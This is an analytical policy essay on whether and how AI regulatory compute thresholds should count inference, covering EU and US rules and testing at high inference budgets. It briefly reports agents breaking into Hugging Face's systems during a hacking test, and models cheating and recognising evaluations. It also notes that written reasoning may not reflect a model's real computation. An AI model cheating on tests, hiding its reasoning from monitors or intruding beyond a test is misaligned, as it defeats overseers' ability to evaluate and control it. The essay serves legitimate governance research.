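Ord's rule of thumb is based on a range in which ten times more inference compute is equivalent to 3 to 10 times more training compute, and the uncertainty multiplies with each further tenfold increase in inference compute. The table gives the effective training compute of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

| Value of ten times more inference | One extra order of inference | Two extra orders | Three extra orders |
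|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times more training | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 5 times more training | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^26 |
| 10 times more training | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |

With three extra orders of magnitude, the model is always above the EU threshold but can be above or below the American one. With two, it can be just below the EU threshold or exactly at the American one. In the last column, the highest total is 37 times the lowest. By comparison, the European Commission allows providers a 30 percent error when they report training compute.

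The choice of weight also determines how many models a regulator has to watch. With three extra orders of magnitude of inference compute, a model passes the EU threshold if its training took more than 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP under the low weight, or more than 10^22 FLOP under the high one. A developer near the threshold would have good reason to dispute the weight, and the evidence isn't strong enough to settle the dispute.

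Adding an inference term to a formula doesn't solve the problems with its training term. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* acknowledges that there is no universal agreement on how to measure a model's compute, and that companies don't always track the exact amount. Companies could also claim that much of the compute contributed nothing to the finished model.

### Ratios and loss

None of these formulas is in force. Two other ideas avoid exchange rates altogether.

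*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests requiring cloud companies to track when a model's inference compute exceeds its training compute by a set amount. This compares two quantities in the same unit instead of using the weighted sum. Generating a single answer would never take nearly that much compute, but a determined customer could approach it over many queries. A thousand H100 chips running at half their peak speed would match the training compute of a 10^24 FLOP model in 23 days.

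Under this comparison, however, the more compute a developer uses in training, the more inference its customers can use before anyone notices. If the level were equal to the training compute, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would get a hundred times the allowance of one trained with 10^24, although it is probably more dangerous to begin with. The paper also concedes that cloud companies would have to learn something about what their customers are computing, which is more intrusive than watching for large training runs.

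Discussion among AI companies has more recently moved towards pre-training loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, which they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss could improve the training half of a combined formula, because it reflects better data and algorithms as well as more compute. It does not help measure inference, because developers record it before the model has learned to reason at length.

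### Why a ceiling makes the formula simpler

Any usable formula needs a ceiling on how much training compute inference can count for, since extra inference eventually stops replacing training. Without a ceiling, and with a weight of 0.7, a model trained with 10^20 FLOP would reach the EU threshold if its developer allowed about 14 million times the ordinary inference, even though the model couldn't use most of it. A ceiling of one order of magnitude of training compute would fit the evidence for most language tasks, and two would fit tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks. For mathematics and coding, the figures that Pistillo and Villalobos use suggest a ceiling of three to four orders of magnitude, but that evidence is the weakest.

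If the ceiling on the credit is one order of magnitude of training compute and the weight is 0.7, a model gets the full credit once it can use about 27 times the ordinary number of tokens. That is 27,000 tokens under the standard used above, and many reasoning models and agents can use far more. Open-weight models have no maximum number of tokens, so they would get the full credit automatically. For all of these models, the formula gives the same result as lowering the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^24.

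The exact amount of inference would matter only for models with tight limits. A developer could keep such a model below the threshold by capping each answer at, say, 3,000 tokens. But a customer could then ask the same question 64 times and take the most common answer, a method that raised R1-Zero's mathematics score by almost 16 points. The cap would therefore lower the model's official total without limiting what a determined customer could do with it.

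A flat adjustment would be easier to apply. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend one for models that developers build by reusing other models, for example through distillation. Because reuse can cut training compute about tenfold, they would lower the threshold for these models by the same factor, to 10^24 in the EU. Ruiloba Portilla cites a similar figure for reasoning models, which did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with ten times more training compute. Lowering the threshold tenfold for reasoning models would cover R1 without requiring agreement on a baseline, a weight or the length of a request. This approach would be close to Ord's lower tier and have the same drawbacks.

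## A threshold on total serving compute

A single answer takes so little compute that a formula has to magnify it before it can affect a legal threshold. Total serving compute, the amount a model uses for all its customers over a period, is large enough to matter without such a formula. The hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters answers a billion requests a day and uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP daily to do so, more than a fifth of its training compute. A legislature could add serving compute to training compute, set a separate limit on it, or limit the chips available for it.

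### Counting a model's whole life

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that regulators could count all the compute used in a model's development and deployment when deciding whether it is a frontier model. Cloud companies would do much of the monitoring, because closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, run in the cloud. These companies would report inference that exceeded the model's training compute by an unspecified margin, unless the customer had authorisation or was a trusted party. The regulator could then investigate the use.

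Without the exemption, nearly every successful chatbot would need permanent authorisation soon after launch, because the hypothetical model's inference overtakes its training compute in 4.5 days. If cloud companies instead applied the test to each customer separately, one customer would need 45 trillion tokens to match the training compute. That is enough for 45,000 jobs of a billion tokens each, so someone with a single dangerous project would fall far short of it.

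Caputo calls this system more intrusive than watching for training runs. A cloud company can spot a large run from the number of chips a customer rents, but it can't tell from the volume of inference whether the customer is a hospital summarising medical records or a group planning cyberattacks. Someone would have to find out which model was running and perhaps read the requests. Caputo values training thresholds partly because they put the burden on a few big companies and leave users alone, and warns that a government able to monitor AI use in detail could abuse people's rights.

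The proposal is tentative. Caputo thinks some broader form of compute governance will probably be necessary, but would turn to invasive monitoring only if risks rose sharply. The proposal might also fail technically, since a model could become dangerous without using an extraordinary amount of compute.

### Popularity and ability

A count of total compute can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a company keeps a strong model for its own use. The model has 300 billion parameters and was trained on 50 trillion tokens, and the company runs it on 100 jobs of a billion tokens each. The table compares it with the hypothetical chatbot.

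| | Popular chatbot | Private model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Inference compute (FLOP) | 2 × 10^24 a day | 6 × 10^22 for all 100 jobs |
| Training plus inference after 100 days (FLOP) | 2.09 × 10^26 | 9.006 × 10^25 |
| When the sum passes 10^26 FLOP | On day 46 | After about 16,700 jobs |

Every 43 minutes, the chatbot uses as much compute as all 100 private jobs combined. If the American thresholds counted all the compute used over a model's lifetime, the chatbot would pass 10^26 FLOP in its seventh week, while the private model, which used ten times as much training compute, would stay below the threshold. Yet if the private model's owner used those 100 jobs to look for security flaws in widely used software, the jobs could affect public safety far more than months of chatbot conversations.

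A separate threshold on serving compute would rank the two models the same way. It would also apply too late for some duties, such as testing before release, because a model that crosses the threshold on day 46 has already been on sale for six weeks.

### Thresholds on capacity

A government could instead measure how much computation a company can run. Executive Order 14110, now revoked, did this alongside its threshold for training. It required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The initial rule applied to machines in one data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. About 100,000 H100 chips would reach that speed, or about 50,000 using 8-bit numbers, which the order's wording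 would also cover. Caputo treats the rule as one of the order's two main compute triggers.

Capacity is easier to check than use. An owner knows a data centre's capacity before running anything, and one with 50,000 chips needs a building and a power supply that are hard to hide. But the order's threshold suits training better than inference. Chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so developers like to keep them close together. A customer's request usually needs only a few chips, so a company could serve the same billion answers a day from ten smaller data centres without having to report any of them.

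The measure also depends on how efficiently the chips run. The hypothetical service performs an average of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second. If its chips ran at a quarter of their peak speed, the service would need a peak capacity of 9.3 × 10^19 FLOP per second, just below the order's threshold. At a fifth of peak speed, it would need 1.16 × 10^20, and a company with all the chips in one place would have to report the cluster.

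Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes caps on both training and inference, with the inference cap also set at 10^20 FLOP per second. Under that cap, the hypothetical model could produce 500 million tokens a second, enough for 10 million copies each writing 50 tokens a second.

Whether such a cap would restrict a chatbot depends on whether its copies count as one system. If they do, the hypothetical service would reach the cap once its traffic had grown 4.3-fold, even if the model had not improved. If each conversation counts separately, ordinary services would stay far below the cap, and only an extremely fast system or a huge group of agents working together would reach it. Counting conversations separately would track risk better, but a regulator would have to find out which copies were cooperating.

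A fixed number of operations per second also becomes a worse measure of what a cluster can do over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same nominal compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### When volume matters

Some harms do grow with the amount a model is used. If one answer in a million contained dangerous medical advice, the hypothetical chatbot would give 1,000 such answers a day. But FLOP are a poor measure of this harm, because the same compute could produce a hundred times as many short replies, and at the same error rate 100,000 of them would be dangerous. The EU's criteria for designating a model include its number of users, which is a closer measure.

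Volume can also show how many copies of a model are running at once. The hypothetical service writes 116 million tokens a second, which is the output of 2.3 million copies writing 50 tokens a second each. A single owner directing all of them could attack thousands of targets at once, whereas copies working for unrelated customers do unrelated things. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's disclosures, reports a smaller incident in which a group of agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. A count of customer use would have left out those agents because they were working for the developer.

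The same is true of agents that help a developer build its next model. 박정환 reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once in August 2026 on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform. If each used a model of the hypothetical size and wrote 50 tokens a second continuously, together they would use 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day, not counting the compute for reading text. That is 1.3 percent of the hypothetical chatbot's daily compute, so doubling the number of these agents would barely change even a total that included internal use.

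Their effect on research could be much larger than that percentage suggests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour can come from people or AI, and research and development (R&D) compute runs the experiments that test their ideas. Doubling labour alone makes progress 46 percent faster, while doubling both labour and R&D compute makes it twice as fast. According to Tadepalli, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed 80 percent of the company's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli lowers this to less than half, arguing that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its R&D compute as AI made its researchers more productive. If that is right, a rule meant to slow AI research should limit all R&D compute.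 A limit on inference would leave out much of the compute used for experiments, and a limit on compute for serving customers would leave out nearly all of it.

### What a regulator would have to add up

The length of the counting period can determine whether a service exceeds the limit. The hypothetical service uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days and 7.3 × 10^26 in a year, so it would exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP per year but not the same limit per 30 days. A lifetime total needs no counting period, but it never falls, so any model that people kept using would eventually pass the limit, even if much stronger models had long since overtaken it.

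Developers could easily avoid a threshold on lifetime compute by updating their models. If a developer replaced its model every 30 days and the count restarted with each version, training and serving compute together would come to only 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP per version. The European Commission treats later versions from the same provider as one model when it counts training compute, and a serving rule could do the same. The total for a version with only a minor safety fix would then include the serving compute of every earlier version.

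Several companies may host the same model. If three cloud companies shared the hypothetical chatbot's traffic equally, each would run 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP of inference a day. Total inference compute would overtake training compute after 4.5 days, but each company's own share would take 13.5 days to do so. To make this comparison, the companies would also need to know the training compute, which developers often keep secret. Records of who owns the chips wouldn't solve the problem, because some developers rent most of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

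Nobody can calculate the total serving compute of an open-weight model, just as nobody can track its compute per task. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Smaller language-model companies and people running open-weight models likely account for some of the rest, so the largest developers' records would omit a good deal of inference.

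The same chips can serve customers in the afternoon and train a model at night. An outside inspector may be able to distinguish these workloads by measuring the electricity a chip draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, detected all 188 episodes in which training was hidden among permitted inference, but the method could fail without warning if the operator was already training when the inspector recorded what permitted work looked like. Even a reliable version wouldn't show how many tokens each model had produced, so that information has to come from the company's own logs.

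### Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures

In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a way to collect and check such logs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that AI companies should regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors should verify the reports. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described the steps for doing this. They want to slow AI development by limiting the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. They don't propose a threshold on serving compute, but their logs would contain most of the information needed for one.

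A company would record all its workloads in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour. Each entry would include the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for inference would add the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later feeds into training. The company would keep transcripts too, except for customers whose data it has agreed not to retain. It would then convert the different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s, and use AI and human reviewers to sort the work into categories. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the result every two weeks and give this illustration:

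| Category | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer inference later used for training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| R&D that makes models more capable | 64% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 2 percent in the second row covers answers that the company sells and later trains on, a case the European Commission's guidelines leave unclear. Dean and Larsen count it towards capabilities, which brings that total to 66 percent.

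Published shares wouldn't reveal how much compute a company used to serve customers, let alone how much each model used. An auditor with access to the logs could work out both in GPU-hours, because every inference entry identifies the model. Converting the result to FLOP would add uncertainty, because chips usually run well below their peak speed.

Lifland describes auditors checking that the compute they can see matches the company's claims and that the company isn't hiding any. Dean and Larsen are most worried about companies doing research on someone else's chips and labelling capabilities work as something else. Each disclosure would include any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error rate. At first, companies would publish these disclosures as part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in a form with stronger penalties for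 misreporting, such as their financial disclosures.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure to cheat. In the blog version of the proposal, they say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

An error of 6 percent would be small enough for a serving threshold. If the company understated its serving compute by that much, the hypothetical chatbot would appear to pass 10^26 FLOP about three days late. The same error would be a much bigger problem when looking for a hidden training run. Suppose the chatbot's 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day made up 21 percent of its developer's compute, as customer inference does in the illustration. Six percent of the developer's total would be 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day, enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP every 18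 days.

A limit on serving conflicts with the purpose of these disclosures. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a slowdown, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier proposal, suggested requiring companies to use at least, say, 70 percent of their compute for customers. These proposals treat serving as the safer use because chips used to serve customers aren't being used to develop more capable models. With a fixed number of chips, a company that moved from 19 to 51 percent would multiply its serving compute by 2.7 and pass a serving threshold sooner, even though its research had slowed.

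They are probably right about ordinary customers, but the distinction has a loophole. Lifland notes that a model sold to the public could do AI research whose results then return to the company. An auditor would therefore need to know something about what large customers were doing, which is the kind of intrusion that worried Caputo.

### What Anthropic has published

Companies can already report some of this. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed compute allocation as one of three measures for the public to follow. The company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

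Anthropic's breakdown covered the week of 13–20 July 2026 and put safety work at 6 percent of the compute used for AI R&D. Published accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of R&D compute used for AI-driven research, while 박정환 lists it as safety's share of that AI-driven research. The disagreement shows the need for one of the Korean summary's two conditions for outside checking, that a company publish its definitions along with its numbers. The other is that someone rerun the company's classifier on a random sample of the work.

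Because the breakdown covers only R&D, it doesn't show how much compute customers used. Anthropic's IPO filing gives a rough idea. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and estimated that less than a third of it went to serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference, which would make inference 40 percent of the total. The serving share appears to have fallen, but the two sources may define their categories differently.

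At the price Heim and Koessler used for training, a third of $8.9 billion would pay for about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. This is a rough upper bound, because prices have changed since their estimate and inference tends to use chips less efficiently. But even a tenth of that compute, used over six months, would be 40 times the EU's training threshold. Any limit on serving compute would have to be far above the existing training thresholds to avoid covering every widely used model.

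Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk assessors have. If it does, outsiders will soon be able to check more of its figures, but they may not be able to publish all they find. METR had extensive access for its October assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

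Serving totals could raise the same concern. If a company published both the FLOP and the tokens for one of its models, a competitor could divide the FLOP by the tokens to estimate how many parameters the model uses per token, which many developers keep secret. A regulator would probably have to accept the detailed figures in confidence and publish only broad ranges.

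## Testing models at the inference budgets users will have

A legislature can also leave the threshold alone and address inference in the duties it places on developers. Training compute would still determine which models a law covers, but developers would have to test those models with as much inference compute as users could apply. Nobody would need to convert between inference and training compute or add up the inference compute used across a whole service. The EU already has a version of this approach for the most capable models.

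### What the Code of Practice requires

Independent experts wrote the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter but not the other two. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list, but both would still have to comply with the EU AI Act for any model with systemic risk.

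The chapter's rules on testing depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods, "such as by adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools". Test-time compute is another name for inference compute, and scaffolding is the software that turns a model into an agent. At a minimum, the elicitation has to match:

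- what people who might misuse the model could get out of it
- how the company expects people to use the model, judging by planned products and known uses of similar models

These conditions can imply very different budgets. A company might sell a chatbot that stops after 100,000 tokens, while a criminal group could use the same model for billions of tokens to break into one bank. The tests have to meet both conditions, so they should use the larger budget. But the Code gives no number for either. It is more specific about the theft of a model's parameters, where companies have to plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A company could sensibly use the €1 million figure to estimate how much compute a criminal group might buy, but the Code doesn't require this.

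The examples of expected use mention scaffolding and tools but not inference compute. Under a recital, however, companies should consider "the computing resources available at inference time" as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

Signatories must do a full risk assessment before release. They also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at points they may define by inference compute or other measures. They must update their report to the Commission when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for releasing the model no longer holds. The Code gives an "increase in inference compute" as one example. If a signatory makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the new version. So raising a limit from 1 million to 100 million tokens per job would require new tests first if the change is "material", a word the Code doesn't define.

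The report must also state the conditions under which the company's case for release would no longer hold. A company could write that it tested the model only up to 50 million tokens per job. If it later let customers use more, it would have to update the report. Such a condition would work much like a legal limit on untested inference, but companies can leave it out.

An exemption weakens the rules further by letting a company skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed an assessment. The company has to show this partly with "light-weight benchmarks", but two models that score the same on such benchmarks can perform very differently at higher inference budgets. The company must also rule out known differences that could increase the risk, which should include a higher token limit, but it doesn't have to compare the models at that limit.

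### How much the budget changes a result

Tests run at low inference budgets can miss dangerous abilities. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8 percent of AISI's hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts at 2 million tokens but might reach 30 percent at 50 million. A developer that tested only at 2 million tokens could conclude that the model was far from dangerous.

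The budget also affects forecasts. When AISI measured the length of hacking tasks that models released over the past year could complete, the trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next level of risk. A company that bases this estimate on low-budget tests will probably predict too late a date.

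A larger token budget is not always enough, because results also depend on how the model uses it. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together used the same number of tokens. The table shows average success rates at the largest budget for each test.

| Test | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
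| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The most surprising result was on HealthBench, where a larger budget for one attempt hardly helped but ten separate attempts raised the success rate by 28 points. That rate counts a success if any of the ten attempts succeeded, so a user would still need a way to recognise the good answer. Even so, an evaluator who only lengthened the attempt would have missed most of what the model could do. But on FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

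METR had a similar surprise with RE-Bench, its test of machine learning research engineering. The test seemed far too hard for the models of 2024, and the researchers expected extra attempts to stop helping quickly. According to joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, scores seemed to level off slightly between 12 and 20 attempts but never quite flattened as the researchers collected more data.

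More compute doesn't help with every task, though. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, rose with spending. On a test of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some competitors, and extra spending brought no meaningful improvement. The comparison covers only two benchmarks, but if this pattern holds more widely, large budgets may help attackers more than defenders, and a company that tested only defensive work would see little reason to raise its budget.

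Frequent failures at the token limit don't prove that the limit was too low. The model that barely gained from a larger budget in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* had regularly used up its tokens on Cybench, apparently without getting closer to a solution.

Evaluators can tell these cases apart by reporting a curve of results at many budgets. They can do this with one experiment at the highest budget, by recording how many tokens each attempt had used when it succeeded and calculating how many attempts would have succeeded under any lower limit. *Beyond Success Rate* describes this kind of comparison as the most credible, because the model and the attempt stay the same. It is still an approximation, since a model told it had fewer tokens might have worked differently.

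### Caparelli Piochi's declared budgets

The Code lets the company choose the budget. Caparelli Piochi would make three additions to the Code so that the choice is visible and the tests are tied to it.

A provider would declare the largest reasoning budget that customers can set for a single call to the model. Regulators would check the declaration against signed specifications of the service and against logs detailed enough for an audit.

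The provider would test for dangerous capabilities at the largest inference budget available to customers, using benchmarks designed for several budgets. Caparelli Piochi argues that safety thresholds based on models without long reasoning are inaccurate for models with it, since a model that reasons for longer can outperform one 14 times its size running at standard settings.

**Reasoning records.** For high-risk uses, the provider would keep the model's full written reasoning and show it to auditors on request.

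The declared budget is the most useful of these because it would give outsiders a number to check. If a company declared 64,000 tokens and tested at 16,000, anyone with both figures could see that the tests fell short. Declaring a budget would also add little work for signatories, which already have to choose an inference budget for their tests.

But a declared limit on each call has the same weakness as a per-call threshold, because an agent can make many calls on one job. With 300 calls of up to 64,000 tokens each, the total can reach 19.2 million tokens. Caparelli Piochi describes an agent built on a model below the training threshold. The model alone, at its standard budget, scores below the level considered dangerous. As an agent with web access and the ability to run code, it searches for weak points, looks up newly published security flaws and tries attacks. To cover this case, a provider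 would also have to declare how many calls and parallel copies it allows per job, and test the complete agent at that total. It could do this for its own agents, but often not for those that other companies build on its model.

The reasoning records have a different weakness, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect the computation that produced its answer. Caparelli Piochi would require developers to disclose practices that can make the records less reliable, such as reasoning that never appears as text and training that rewards individual reasoning steps, but concedes that making written reasoning trustworthy is an open research problem. The EU could adopt the declaration and the tests without waiting for the records, since neither depends on solving that problem. The Code already requires signatories to let some outside evaluators see a model's written reasoning where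 it exists.

Caparelli Piochi concedes other limits. The declaration works only where the provider runs the model, because a statement in an open-weight model's documentation does not restrict users. A distilled model can inherit a larger model's abilities without extra inference, so it would need a separate rule on disclosing its origins. The proposal is also written for EU law, though Caparelli Piochi thinks the British and American AI institutes could use the same tests.

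### What testing at high budgets costs

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI's set of hacking puzzles in the study by McFadyen and colleagues had 71 tasks, with five attempts at each, so the whole set costs about $3,600 per model. If the price rose in proportion to the token budget, the set would cost about $71,000 with a billion tokens per attempt and $710,000 with 10 billion, the limit on Epoch AI's MirrorCode leaderboard. A company that spends billions of dollars on compute can afford this for its main models. A university or small testing organisation usually can't, especially since a full assessment covers several kinds of risk.

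The returns also shrink, since success rates rise only with the logarithm of the budget. In its study with AISI, Irregular suggests choosing a budget using the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high at very low budgets, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the model is mostly wasting tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a reasonable guide to what an attacker with many possible targets would spend, but safety tests should also use larger budgets because a government could spend more on the one target it cares about.

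AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", which it would find by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. This would be a better regulatory standard than a fixed number of tokens because it would be higher for models that make good use of long runs than for those that don't.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. The Code considers at least 20 business days, or about a month, appropriate for most evaluations. In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture at Stanford, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026) pointed out that the only sure way to learn what a model will do after a month of work is to run it for a month. One such run would take the whole evaluation period, leaving no time to fix a software fault and start again. Running copies in parallel doesn't solve this, since it shows only what many shorter runs achieve.

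Outside testers often have less time and access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often share a single connection to a model and quickly reach its usage cap, so they can't finish large tests before the release. The Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators enough compute for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs", including parallel and repeated runs. A low shared cap would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. More compute won't solve every problem with these tests, though. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is testing them.

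### When users can exceed the tested budget

However much a company spends on testing, some users may spend more. Brown says that safety tests typically cost less than $100, while a determined government could easily spend $10 million on inference, at least 100,000 times as much. No developer will spend $10 million testing every model. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown therefore proposes evaluating models by plotting their performance against compute, and revising companies' safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use. Evaluators would run tests at budgets they can afford and extrapolate the results to larger ones.

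Suppose a company regards a 50 percent success rate on a set of hacking tasks as dangerous, and its model, like AISI's example, succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 percent at 50 million. If the success rate keeps rising linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, each tenfold increase in the budget adds about 18 percentage points. The model would reach 48 percent at 500 million tokens and pass 50 percent at about 660 million. Although the company never observed more than 30 percent, it should probably treat the model as dangerous if it lets customers use 500 million tokens, because a projection from two measurements could easily be off by more than 2 percentage points. The Code supports this caution by requiring signatories to include a safety margin in their decisions, partly to allow for tests that failed to draw out a model's full abilities.

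A projection can also be much too high, because many models stop improving at some budget. It can be too low if the test has too few hard tasks. On AISI's simulated corporate network, the oldest and newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both levelled off within 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 did so because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the attack. Some of the newest models also succeeded in nearly all attempts at the longest tasks in AISI's set of hacking puzzles with only 2.5 million tokens. Testing those models at a higher budget would reveal little without harder tasks.

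Companies could instead prevent users from exceeding the tested budget. A limit on each job is easy to set, but users could avoid it by starting a new job, as they could with a per-task threshold. A company could also add up usage by account and review customers whose work seems to continue across many jobs. It would sometimes miss a user with several accounts, but it would learn when ordinary customers regularly exceed the tested budget. Under the Code, a material change in how people use the model is already a reason to reassess it.

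Other people's software makes the maximum harder to define. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that developers can't foresee every way that users will improve a model's performance after release. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They suggest that testers ask what "an actor with given resources" could get out of a model in a given time, rather than look for its absolute limit. For a hacking test, that actor might be a small criminal group with $100,000 and three months. Evaluators could then convert the dollar budget into tokens at current prices.

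That budget has to grow as prices fall. Brown suggests that an ability that costs $1 million to elicit today might cost $100 next year. Some of that drop will come from newer models, but an unchanged model also gets cheaper to run. The Code requires companies to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with an exception if a model's capabilities and conditions of use haven't changed. A company might rely on that exception even though a criminal group could now afford ten times more inference than the company had assumed.

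Open-weight models need the largest test budgets, because their developers can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Before release, a developer should test such a model at the budget a well-funded misuser could afford over the years the model will remain available. Setting that budget requires guessing future prices, but the developer can't correct it after release if it was too low.

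### Models below the trigger

These duties apply only to models the law already covers. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to undergo the Code's tests unless the European Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk, even if customers can run it for a billion tokens per job. Caparelli Piochi's proposal would have the same gap if the EU added it to this chapter of the Code, although the paper begins with DeepSeek-R1, which is below the threshold.

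Small open-weight models are the clearest case. Goemans and colleagues report that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used recursive self-aggregation, a method in which a model repeatedly combines its own attempts into better ones. By the standard formula, a model that small would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold. Goemans and colleagues warn that people who want to do harm may choose open-weight models like this to avoid the safeguards on closed ones.

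Extending the full set of tests to every such model would go far beyond what the Code's chairs planned. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they said they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They also doubted that 10^25 FLOP would remain the right threshold.

The Commission could in principle fill the gap by designating models below the threshold, but it needs evidence that a model is unusually capable. The best evidence may come from tests at high inference budgets, which nobody has to run on these models. A low-budget score could make a model look harmless, so neither the Commission nor its panel of scientific experts would have a reason to look further.

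The Commission could run a few of these tests itself. At AISI's prices, a set of hacking tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt costs a few thousand dollars per model, so compute would be a small expense even for 50 models a year. Staff time would be scarcer because the Commission's evaluation unit is small. The Commission could start with reasoning models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, where extra inference is most likely to make up for less training compute, and test smaller ones when outside researchers report surprising results. If a model did much better at high inference budgets, the Commission could use the results to support a designation, and the provider would then have to do the full assessment. For an open-weight model, that assessment would come after people had downloaded it.

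## The case for leaving inference out of the threshold

High-budget tests apply only to models that a law already covers. Counting inference towards the threshold could extend these tests to models like DeepSeek-R1, but it could also stop the threshold from working as a quick way to sort models. Most of the case against counting inference follows from Heim and Koessler's view of what a threshold is for.

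### What a first filter has to do

They divide the design of a rule into five questions: which risks to reduce, which models could cause them, what measurable feature those models share, what value of that feature should trigger the rule, and what the rule should require. If the measure is crude, the requirements should be light and easy to reverse, such as notifying the government and testing the model. Burdensome or permanent restrictions need better evidence, which the tests can provide.

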